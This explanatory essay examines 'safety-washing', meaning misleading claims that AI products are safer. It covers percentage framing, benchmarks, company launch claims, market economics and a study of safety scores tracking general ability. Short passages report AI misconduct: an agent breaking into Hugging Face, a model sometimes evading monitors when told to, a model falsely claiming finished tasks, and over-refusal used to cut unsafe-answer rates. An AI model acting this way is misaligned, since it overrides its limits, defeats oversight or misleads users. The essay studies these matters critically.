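# Safety-washing in AI companies: when claims to be safer rest on small differences between products

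## What safety-washing means

Safety-washing means misleading people about how safe an artificial intelligence (AI) product is, or about how much its maker does for safety. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", the older term for companies' misleading environmental claims. Safety-washing can involve outright falsehoods, but in a subtler form, a company presents a small but real difference between its product and a rival's as a reason to feel safer.

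Suppose a company accurately advertises that its new chatbot gives "half as many unsafe answers" as the leading rival. On the company's test, the rival answered 2% of the prompts unsafely and the new chatbot 1%. A reader may conclude that the new chatbot did better on that test, but this result alone doesn't establish whether its users will come to less harm.

### Half as many unsafe answers

When the rate of unsafe answers falls from 2% to 1%, the relative difference is 50%, or (2 − 1) / 2, and the absolute difference is one percentage point. A company could also describe this result as "99% safe answers, against 98%", which sounds like very little. A fall from 40% to 20% is also a halving, but it removes 20 unsafe answers per hundred test prompts instead of one, so readers who are told only that the rate halved cannot tell which kind of change occurred.

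Test prompts also differ from ordinary use, because testers pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble. If one everyday message in a thousand resembles them, then 100,000 messages contain about 100 risky ones, and switching to the new chatbot cuts the expected number of unsafe answers from two to one. A single customer might reasonably ignore that. For a service that handles a billion messages a day, the same rates mean 10,000 unsafe answers daily instead of 20,000, and if each could seriously hurt somebody, the difference matters a great deal. The importance of a percentage difference therefore depends on how often the risky situation comes up and how bad the outcome is.

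Percentages of this kind often come from a safety benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or prompts that researchers use to score how safely AI models behave. A benchmark may cover only one kind of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites ToxiGen, which covers hate speech, and SafeText, which covers physical safety. A good result on hate speech is poor evidence that a model will avoid giving dangerous advice.

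Other figures come from red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a specified test. If 10 of 200 attempts produce something harmful, the rate is 5%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by researchers at Huawei, compares 32 models by this measure, counting lower rates as stronger safety. It names a "top-three safest", meaning the three models that were hardest to break with the attacks the researchers tried. Such a ranking doesn't show how often a chatbot will give bad medical advice to someone who never attacks it.

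Test results also depend on whether the testers examined a model or a product. A model is the trained system that generates the answers. A product combines the model with an interface and safeguards, meaning the training, filters, monitoring and account rules that limit what it will do. The Huawei researchers found that commercial services ran extra risk when they let users write the opening words of the model's reply. A company could remove that feature without changing the model. A score for the model alone may therefore overstate or understate the safety of the app that customers use.

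An easy way to lower a chatbot's rate of unsafe answers is to make it refuse more requests. A chatbot that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. Refusing harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a stuck process, is called over-refusal, and researchers have built separate tests for it, including XSTest. If the new chatbot went from 2% to 1% by refusing many more harmless questions, the slogan leaves out that it also became less useful.

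A careful reader would look for these details in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety measures. The developer writes the card and usually picks the tests, but the card can still explain how the developer arrived at a number, which an advertisement rarely does.

### Where the word comes from

*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the internet forum LessWrong, opens with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. By Scholl's account, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that present it as evidence of environmental care. Scholl took the figures from a book hostile to the company and warned that they might mislead, having confirmed only that the preserve and the advertisements exist. The preserve presumably benefits the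 butterflies, but it is misleading to use it as evidence of how the company as a whole behaves.

Scholl expected the same thing in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. As the field attracted money and attention, more people would gain by making their projects look friendlier to alignment than they were. Scholl's example was a new company that wanted to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but had not spoken to anyone there and knew the plans only from the company's website. This is thin evidence that safety-washing was already common, but Scholl only aimed to name the practice so that people could notice and avoid it more easily.

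A second forum post, in January 2023, defined safety-washing more fully as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company. Most later discussion fits this definition. The post also listed ways to safety-wash. A company can concentrate on whichever approach to safety suits it. It can use the word "safety" for other qualities the public wants, such as freedom from bias. It can set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. Or it can encourage the idea that worries about AI are crazy.

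The same post named four harms. The first is confusion, as terms lose their meaning and people lose track of what matters. The second is accidental harm, when people work for a company or fund it without knowing what damage it does. The third is false security, which leads everyone to prepare too little. The fourth is a thwarted incentive, since a company that can win approval with a label has less reason to pay for actual safety work. The post argued for these harms by analogy with greenwashing and did not measure them. For claims about small differences, the thwarted incentive seems the most serious. If going from 2% to 1% on a convenient test earns the customer's trust, the company gains no extra trust from work that would prevent more harm but cost more.

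People inside the field can be fooled too. MathiasKB, a commenter on Scholl's post, had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and came to think they had mistakenly chosen something that looked like a contribution to safety. MathiasKB thought many colleagues were making similar mistakes.

Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. Another commenter, jacquesthibs, recalled hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps in private chat groups. Scholl replied that a search before writing had found little. Both can be right, since search engines find little of that kind of talk.

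Critics have since applied the word to other targets. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applied it to the meeting of governments and technology companies at Bletchley Park in England. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* made the charge without using the word, accusing the AI company Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Some researchers also use the term more narrowly to mean passing off gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety, as in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and the research paper *Safetywashing* (2024).

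Safety-washing is easy to confuse with ethics washing and AI washing. Ethics washing is a show of ethical principles, boards or guidelines that changes little in what a company does. AI washing makes a product sound cleverer than it is. *Criminally Overhyped* (Hodge, 2026) describes it as exaggerating or inventing the use of AI. Fortune (2026) gives the example of Allbirds, a shoe company whose share price jumped 600% after it vaguely announced that it would turn to AI. A single statement can combine AI washing with safety-washing, which makes a product sound less dangerous than it is.

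### Four kinds of claim

The slogan about half as many unsafe answers could belong to any of four cases, depending on the facts behind it.

The crudest form of safety-washing is a false claim. The company may never have run the test, or the rival may have done just as well. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes an old deception of this kind, in which a company sells a product as "AI" while people behind the scenes make the decisions. Such a product isn't necessarily unsafe in itself, but it becomes dangerous when buyers trust it too much. A false claim about safety can lead to the same misplaced trust.

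The slogan could be true but trivial. Halving the rate may mean only one fewer mild lapse per hundred deliberately awkward prompts, and the difference may vanish when somebody repeats the test with other prompts. A difference is marginal if it is too small, too uncertain or too dependent on the test to change the harm that a user should expect. The company commits safety-washing when it presents such a difference as a reason to feel safer, but not when it only publishes the two rates and describes the test.

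A claim that is true and describes a large difference can also mislead if it concerns a different harm from the one the customer is worried about. Suppose a chatbot gives far fewer hateful answers than its rivals, and a parent worries that their child will become dependent on it. If the company tells this parent that its product is "safer" based on the hate-speech result, it misleads them even though its figures are accurate. *Brainrot* (2026), a study of which harms companies and researchers attend to, reports that discrimination and hate speech have always been a primary concern in the development of such systems, and argues that addiction and the loss of skills are overlooked.

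Critics disagree about what the wrong thing is. The January 2023 forum post criticized companies that talk about bias when the public fears something worse. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint about OpenAI. It says the company's executives framed safety around catastrophe and deflected attention from more immediate problems such as lost jobs. Both subjects are legitimate, but a company is at fault when it lets an audience believe that a result about one harm covers another. A safety claim should therefore be judged by what its audience would take "safe" to mean.

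Finally, the claim could be true and important. For example, attackers might get dangerous instructions out of the rival in 40% of attempts and out of the new chatbot in 4%, outside testers using other methods might find a similar gap, and the new chatbot might refuse no more harmless requests than the old one. This would be a real safety difference because it exceeds chance, holds under fair and varied tests, and changes the expected harm in use. The company could advertise it, and profit from doing so, without safety-washing. Dismissing the claim because a company made it would also be a mistake. Users would lose some protection, and companies would learn that real improvement earns no credit.

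People who use the word "safety-washing" disagree about whether it requires an intention to deceive. In one forum argument about research at an AI company, a participant said that intent is part of the meaning, so "accidental" safety-washing makes no more sense than accidental first-degree murder. Another answered that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming, because people find reasons to believe whatever suits their employer's interests. Scholl had already acknowledged that some of the hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels, a standard example of greenwashing, come from people who earnestly care. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* likewise counts false claims as a problem whether "intentional or otherwise", and the research abstract *Safety Washing* defines the term without reference to motive, as the systematic overestimation of models' safety by current tests.

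The better definition of safety-washing does not require intent to mislead. A customer who relies on a misleading claim runs the same risk whatever the company believed, and outsiders can compare a claim with its evidence but can seldom know what an executive intended. People still hear the term as an accusation when it is applied to them. A critic who has shown only that a claim is misleading should say only that, because saying the company lied requires further evidence about what it knew.

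### If nobody agrees what "safe" means

A commenter on the January 2023 post challenged the whole idea of safety-washing, arguing that because nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, nobody can show objectively that a company is doing it wrong. By contrast, anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or at how a farm treats its animals. The term "safety-washing" would then become a way to attack people who favour a different approach. The post's author largely agreed but doubted that the right approach to the climate or to humane farming is as clear as the comparison assumes.

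Fearnley and Habli (2025) support this objection in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They find no clear consensus, in practice or in research, on what a safe AI system is. They start from safety science, the engineering discipline behind standards for cars, aircraft and power stations. In that field, "safe" commonly means free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Their explanation for the lack of consensus is that the word has since widened in talk about AI, a process psychologists call concept creep. It has spread sideways to new kinds of harm, such as unjust treatment of whole groups and the possible extinction of humanity, and downwards to milder harms, such as damage to a user's mood and emotional wellbeing.

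Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the widening is good or bad. It helps people notice harms that the older definition missed, but it also lets the word cover so much that it may stop meaning anything in practice. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that a 2023 international declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Such a broad word is convenient for a marketing department, because a company that tests for twenty harms will probably beat its rivals on one or two of them, which makes "safer" true in some sense.

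Companies also help define "safe". De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 safety documents from three major AI companies. They found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments while leaving it unclear who must answer when something goes wrong. Because the study is an interpretive reading of company documents, it cannot show whether any product is more or less dangerous. It does suggest that buyers should be wary of relying on a company's own definition of "safe".

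All this weakens specific claims much less than sweeping ones. People who disagree about whether AI safety is mainly about extinction, injustice or mental health can still agree on how many times a chatbot explained how to make a poison when testers asked it 500 times. Once a company names the harm, the product and the conditions of use, others can repeat the test and count. Fearnley and Habli describe the safety case, which is built on the same principle and began in the British nuclear industry more than six decades ago. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a particular context. They think the broader meaning of "safety" may even improve such arguments, because it obliges people to state which harms they mean.

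It is also easier to check whether a product is safer than a rival than whether it is safe. To call a product safe, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Fearnley and Habli stress that this is a value judgement with no universal standard. Checking whether it is better than a rival at withholding instructions for a poison requires only a fair test of how often each product does so. But a company that claims its product is safer overall is making value judgements again, since the product may do better on poisons and worse on emotional dependence, and no measurement can settle how much weight each harm should get. A claim of "half as many unsafe answers" depends on the same weighting without stating it.

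## How AI companies present their products as safer, and why it pays

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI called it "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a notice on its own forum. A reader could fairly take this to mean that Astra does what people intend more reliably than any rival.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra "causes fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier models tested" (frontier models are the most capable ones available). OpenAI made narrower claims elsewhere at the same time. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the launch, compares Astra only with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also compared Astra only with the company's own products when he called it OpenAI's "most aligned model ever" in the interview behind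 Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. OpenAI's test results support these narrower claims much better than they support the claim in the launch post.

### The figures behind a superlative

OpenAI's main evidence against its rivals is a test of how models behave when they operate a computer for somebody. OpenAI designed the test itself and chose tasks that were likely to go wrong, for example by exposing confidential information or deleting data. The launch post contained these rates of unintended outcomes:

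| Model | Developer | Extra protections off | Automated review on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 9.5% | no figure |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 11.5% | no figure |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 18.3% | no figure |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | no figure | no figure |

A week later, in a post for business customers also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra produced unintended outcomes "74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1". That figure is correct, since Astra's rate was 2.4% and Fable's was 9.5%. The absolute difference is 7.1 percentage points, on tasks that OpenAI had picked for their difficulty. If other testers found a similar gap, it would matter to a business that lets an AI system handle its files. But OpenAI gave neither the number of tasks in the post nor a confidence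 interval, which shows how much a result could be due to chance. A rate of 2.4% could mean one failure in 42 tasks or 24 in 1,000, and the larger test would be much stronger evidence.

To make the comparison fair, OpenAI turned off the protections it normally gives customers, such as automated review of risky actions, and ran every model through the same generic software. That is reasonable for judging which model behaves better, but customers buy a product with its protections on. Automated review cut the gap between OpenAI's own two models from 19.6 points to 2.5. OpenAI published no figure for the Claude models with comparable protections, so a buyer cannot tell how much of Astra's 7.1-point lead would remain in ordinary use.

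The word "world" is broader than the evidence supports. The results table has no column for xAI or Meta, and the entry for Google's model is blank. Only one of the six alignment rows includes a score for any rival.

In one of the other five rows, Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.2% on a test of whether a model will overstep its limits when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI had built the test after one of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The caution is a sensible reading of a score of zero, but anyone who saw only the launch post would have missed it.

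The business post described Astra as "our most aligned model yet" but also left out that its written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI acknowledged this decline in both the launch post and the safety overview. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. The company deserves credit for publishing this prominently on launch day, but a business deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its systems would presumably want the business post to mention the decline too.

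### Comparing a model with its own predecessors

Anthropic has mostly avoided direct safety comparisons with competitors in its launch material. A table on its product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon only on ability. On safety, Anthropic promises "robust safeguards" for cybersecurity and biology and refers readers to the system card.

In that table's row on cybersecurity skill, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%. According to a footnote, each lab's scores come from "unique tasks", so the two can't be compared directly.

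Anthropic usually compares a new model's behavior with that of its own older models. When it launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described the model's level of misaligned behavior as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior compared to Opus 5". Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse somewhat more readily, though it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Anthropic disclosed a small deterioration that outsiders might never have noticed, which is the opposite of inflating a small improvement.

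A company can more easily make a fair comparison between a model and its predecessor, since it controls both. But that comparison doesn't help a customer choose between companies. If one developer's model improves from poor to average on safety while another's slips from excellent to very good, the first developer can advertise an improvement even though the second's model is still safer.

A company can also compare itself with rivals and disclose the bias in the comparison. Meta's 2023 paper introducing its Llama 2 models included a chart of how human raters judged answers from Llama 2 and several rivals to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Llama 2 did well, but Meta warned beside the chart that the raters had applied Meta's own content standards, which probably favored its models. Without that warning, readers would have taken the chart as stronger evidence than it was.

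### Outside ratings, careful processes and special features

Companies can also gain credibility by citing someone else's test. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet seen on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security firm. The benchmark covers prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. An outside benchmark is better evidence than a company's own because the company cannot tailor the tasks to its model, but the company still chooses which outside results to put in its summary. Anthropic gave no rate and named no competitor in its sentence about Gray Swan, so readers learned Mythos 5's rank but not the size of its lead. To its credit, Anthropic wrote in the same paragraph that the model's overall resistance to attacks was "broadly comparable" to that of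 two earlier Claude models.

Other claims are about how much care a company takes. A Google post about one of its Gemini 4 models is titled *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing, monitoring after launch and a program that gives trusted users wider access. OpenAI's card for Astra includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a safety lab. Anthropic tells customers on its Fable 5.2 page that it tests its models "extensively" against its own standards.

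Safety work such as external testing is necessary, but buyers who read a description of it learn what the company did, not how safe the product is. Two developers can hire the same testers and get very different results. The phrase "independent external testing" is informative only if buyers also know what the testers could examine, what they found, whether they were free to publish it and whether the company fixed the problems.

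When eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to young users, the company responded that ChatGPT had age-specific protections that many other AI products lack (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) quoted the phrase "industry-leading age-specific protections". Outsiders can check whether a product has a given feature, so this kind of claim is easier to verify than "most aligned". But "many other AI products" could include obscure apps with no protections at all, so a parent choosing between ChatGPT and one or two well-known rivals learns little from the comparison. The existence of a protection also does not show how often it works.

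### The model that is too dangerous to release

A company can even advertise its product by warning about it. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only a handful of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On June 9 it released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the release came less than three months after the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The phrase "too dangerous to release" appears in a photo caption in Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), as the journalist's summary of Anthropic's position rather than a quotation from the company.

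Anthropic's wording was more careful in some places than in others. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use", which sounds like a guarantee. It then explained that when a user's request touches certain topics, such as cybersecurity, safeguards pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that they sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the version without some of these safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and wrote that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world".

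That last statement is both a warning and a boast. A reader who believes the model is dangerous must also believe it is powerful, and a company that holds it back looks both talented and responsible.

OpenAI and Google soon limited early access in similar ways. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers could use the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. Semafor noted the similarity to Anthropic's restricted release in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). In October, Google gave cyberdefenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*.

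By November, safety was less prominent in OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales material, where it was one selling point among several. The summary at the top of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better work at lower cost, and the section on safety and alignment comes second to last. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with coding, electronics and black holes, but soon adds that safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone.

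### Why buyers struggle to reward real safety

The economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* describes the underlying problem in the market for used cars. Sellers know whether their cars are reliable but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls and buyers lower their offers further. In the extreme case, only the bad cars, or lemons, remain on sale.

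The same thing can happen with safety. Suppose that good safeguards cost a chatbot company $6 per customer and are worth $10 to each customer. Everyone would be better off with them. But if customers cannot tell which products have good safeguards and think that half of them do, they will pay only about $5 extra for any of them. The careful company then spends $6 to earn the same $5 that a careless one earns without spending anything. The careful company will be tempted to cut its safeguards, and once customers suspect this, they will stop paying extra.

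Customers may not be able to tell which of two products is safer from using them. If one chatbot causes serious harm once in every 100,000 conversations and its rival once in every 50,000, a person who has one conversation a day for a year has about a 0.4% chance of being harmed by the first and a 0.7% chance with the second. More than 99% of either company's customers would see nothing wrong, and most would conclude that they chose well. But if each chatbot had 100 million such users, the rival would seriously harm hundreds of thousands more people a year than the first. Customers may also never discover some harms, such as a subtly wrong answer or an agent sharing a confidential file.

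Economists use the term "credence attribute" for a quality that customers can't judge even after using a product. Customers have to rely on what others tell them, and the company has the most to gain from reassuring them. Writing a safety claim on a web page costs almost nothing, while building better safeguards requires researchers and computing power and sometimes reduces sales.

Companies have more reason to advertise small differences in safety when their products are otherwise alike. At launch, Astra cost $10 per million input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, OpenAI's launch table gave Astra 96.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3% and Fable 5.1 93.7%, though the gaps were much wider on some other tests. If a customer finds the price and quality much the same,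 a salesperson needs another reason for them to prefer one product, and "safer" is a good one. It lets buyers feel they have chosen wisely, and it gives employees a way to defend the choice to their boss if something goes wrong. Once the company has made the sale, it has less reason to find out whether the difference would appear again in a second test.

OpenAI's safety overview also reports a relative difference. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. The large number of tasks makes the result more believable, but the overview doesn't give the number of flags, so readers can't work out the absolute difference.

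### When a claim deserves belief

Michael Spence, another economist, explained in 1973 how an informed person can sometimes convince an uninformed one. In his example, a degree can persuade an employer that an applicant is capable even if the applicant learned nothing useful. This works if getting the degree is harder for less capable people. In general, a signal separates good sellers from bad ones when sending it is worthwhile only for the good ones.

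For example, an AI company might promise to pay $1 million for every serious failure of a specified kind. Suppose a company with good safeguards expects one such failure a year, and a careless company expects ten. If the promise would bring either company an extra $5 million a year in profit before payouts, the careful company would gain $4 million a year by making it, and the careless one would lose $5 million. The promise is therefore evidence of good safeguards, even for customers who don't know how the safeguards work.

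By this standard, "the world's most aligned model" is a poor signal, since a careless company can say it as easily as a careful one. A score on a private test is only slightly better, because nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Buyers learn more from independent testing if the testers choose the methods and can publish embarrassing results, since a company with a worse product then has more to fear from the test. The reports mentioned above would be strong signals to the extent that the testers had those freedoms.

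A company's sacrifices for safety don't by themselves show that its product is safer. OpenAI reported that it monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers have it use tools, at "significant compute cost", and Anthropic accepts that its safeguards will annoy some people who make harmless requests. Both measures suggest that the companies are willing to give something up. But a monitoring system that misses most dangerous behavior could cost as much as one that catches it, and an imprecise filter annoys customers at least as much as a precise one.

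Withholding a model is similarly hard to interpret. The company loses sales, which makes its warning more believable than a warning alone. But a company with excellent safeguards would have less need to withhold its model, and the publicity may later make up for some of the lost revenue.

Admissions that hurt the company are more persuasive. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to invent a "slight regression", and OpenAI had none to invent a decline in its ability to monitor Astra. Such admissions also make the surrounding claims somewhat more believable, because a company that publishes some bad results is less likely to be hiding others. This is only modest evidence, since a cynical company could admit minor faults to distract from serious ones.

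### Whether a reputation for safety sells AI

According to *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credited the company's emphasis on safety with assuring corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors'. Amodei talks to large customers and is well placed to know what they ask about, but he also has a strong motive to believe that they reward the company's principles. Businesses may have chosen Claude mainly because it writes good code, and then mentioned safety because it sounded responsible.

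Surveys show that many Americans have worries about AI that a company could try to ease. Gioino cites a Gallup poll in which nearly half of American adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, and a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. But people kept using AI more despite their distrust. Distrust of AI in general doesn't show that people will switch to the company they consider safest, or that they could say which company that is.

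An experiment could provide better evidence by showing similar buyers the same product at the same price, with and without the safety claim. Sales figures after a well-publicized failure could also help, if nothing else about the product changed at the same time. It is plausible that safety helps sell AI to cautious businesses, but without such evidence the size of the effect can't be estimated reliably.

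Claiming to be safer may benefit a company even if few customers care about safety. A reputation for safety can attract employees and investors, as critics of Anthropic have complained, and it may make regulators more sympathetic.

### Racing to the top, or selling fear

Amodei has defended competition over safety as a "race to the top". In his account, when one company adopts a good practice and talks about it, customers, employees and officials ask its rivals why they don't do the same. The rivals copy the practice, so the first company loses its advantage and has to find another improvement to stand out. Even a company with selfish motives can therefore raise standards for everyone.

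Competition for customers could explain why restricted releases spread in 2026. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks, and within months OpenAI and Google had made comparable arrangements. But the companies may also have acted separately because their models had developed similar dangerous abilities, or because of government pressure. Semafor mentioned that Mythos had drawn regulatory scrutiny and that the Pentagon had banned it.

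Competition raises safety to the extent that buyers can tell better safety from better publicity, and Akerlof's buyers could not make a similar distinction between good and bad used cars. Rivals copy what they and their customers can see. If customers can see whether a company has outside testers but not whether the testing is any good, companies will race to hire testers and may not race to fix the problems those testers find. If customers respond to rankings, companies will work on the tests that determine them.

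Other critics think the talk of danger is itself marketing. Uljan Sharka, the head of the Italian AI company Domyn, made this charge in Axios in September 2026. Sharka competes with the large American developers and so has an interest in playing down their products, just as they have an interest in making those products seem powerful. The charge is still somewhat persuasive, because AI companies, unlike those in most industries, can describe a product as a threat to the world's computers and expect customers to want it more.

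Still, a warning can be both good publicity and true. OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on one benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. In another test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. If those results are right, the danger was real. Anthropic's quick change of mind about public release could mean that it exaggerated the original danger, or that it built adequate safeguards in under three months. Fable 5 did not give the public everything that Mythos could do, which supports the second explanation. Independent attempts to get around those safeguards would help settle the matter, but knowing the company's motives would not.

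Airlines took nearly the opposite approach. Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s American carriers followed unwritten rules against advertising anything that might remind people of a crash, including mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and even maintenance work. Pan Am broke these rules in the 1980s, when it assured passengers of its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Gioino concludes that Amodei's constant talk of safety may likewise lead people to associate both AI and Anthropic with danger.

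That may be good advice about advertising, but keeping quiet about safety would not have made flying safer. Passengers are no better able to inspect an aircraft than chatbot users are to inspect a model, but they can board without comparing airlines' safety records because public authorities set minimum standards, license the carriers and investigate crashes. An airline that boasted of being slightly safer than its rivals would mostly remind passengers that planes crash. AI companies' customers have much less outside assurance, so they still have to ask how safe a product is, and a company can respond by claiming that its product is safer.

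## Safety scores that mostly measure general ability

A company that wants to call its new model safer usually points to a test score. But on many safety tests, scores rise whenever a model's general ability improves, whether or not anyone worked on its safety. If a test measures truthfulness with factual questions, for example, a model that has learned more facts will score higher. Its developer can then report this as progress in honesty, even if the model is just as likely to lie as its predecessor.

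In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and eleven colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, examined how often safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. They ran a wide range of safety benchmarks on 26 chat models and calculated each benchmark's capabilities correlation, which is how closely the models' ranking on that benchmark follows their ranking on general ability. By their count, around half of the benchmarks followed general ability closely.

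### One number for general ability

The researchers started with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve ability tests in subjects such as math, medicine and common sense. Because some tests are harder than others, the researchers standardized each column by subtracting its average from each score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A standardized score of 1.5 on any test means that the model scored 1.5 standard deviations above that test's average.

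They then used principal component analysis to reduce the twelve columns to one. This method finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most, while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. Tests on which the same models do well get large weights, and a test unrelated to the others gets a small one. The researchers used the resulting sum, called the first principal component, as each model's ability score. It captured 70.8% of the variation across the twelve tests, so a single number describes most of the differences in ability among these models.

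Finally, the researchers flipped any safety score on which a high number meant danger, then compared rankings using Spearman's correlation. It is 100% when two rankings are identical, −100% when one is the reverse of the other, and near zero when they are unrelated.

Here is the same calculation for five invented models, with two ability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Math | Knowledge | Ability score (rank) | Moral quiz (rank) | Resisting flattery (rank) |
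|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 55 | −2.12 (5) | 60 (5) | 70 (1) |
| B | 50 | 75 | 0.00 (3) | 85 (2) | 64 (2) |
| C | 60 | 65 | −0.35 (4) | 74 (4) | 58 (3) |
| D | 70 | 70 | 0.35 (2) | 81 (3) | 41 (5) |
| E | 90 | 85 | 2.12 (1) | 92 (1) | 45 (4) |

The math scores have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, so model A's 30 becomes a standardized score of −1.5. The knowledge scores have an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, so A's 55 also becomes −1.5. With only two tests whose scores tend to rise together, the first principal component weights them equally, and the ability score is the sum of the two standardized scores divided by √2. For A that is −3 / √2, or about −2.12.

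Spearman's formula for *n* models is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. On the moral quiz, B and D are each one place away from their ability rank and the other models match exactly, so *S* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On the flattery test, *S* is 36 and the correlation is −80%. A developer that replaces C with E can truthfully advertise a rise from 74 to 92 on the moral quiz, but its new model is worse at resisting flattery, scoring 45 instead of 58.

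### Knowing what is right and doing it

These are some of the real results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Correct judgments about everyday moral situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Correct answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind that people prefer | 78.7% |
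| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous version | No stereotyped guesses when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less ruthless play in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Answers that don't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The researchers gave two correlations for comparison. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%, and the ability tests in the study had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ETHICS scores were therefore correlated with general ability about as strongly as SAT math scores are with ACT math scores, and more strongly than the ability tests typically were with one another. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

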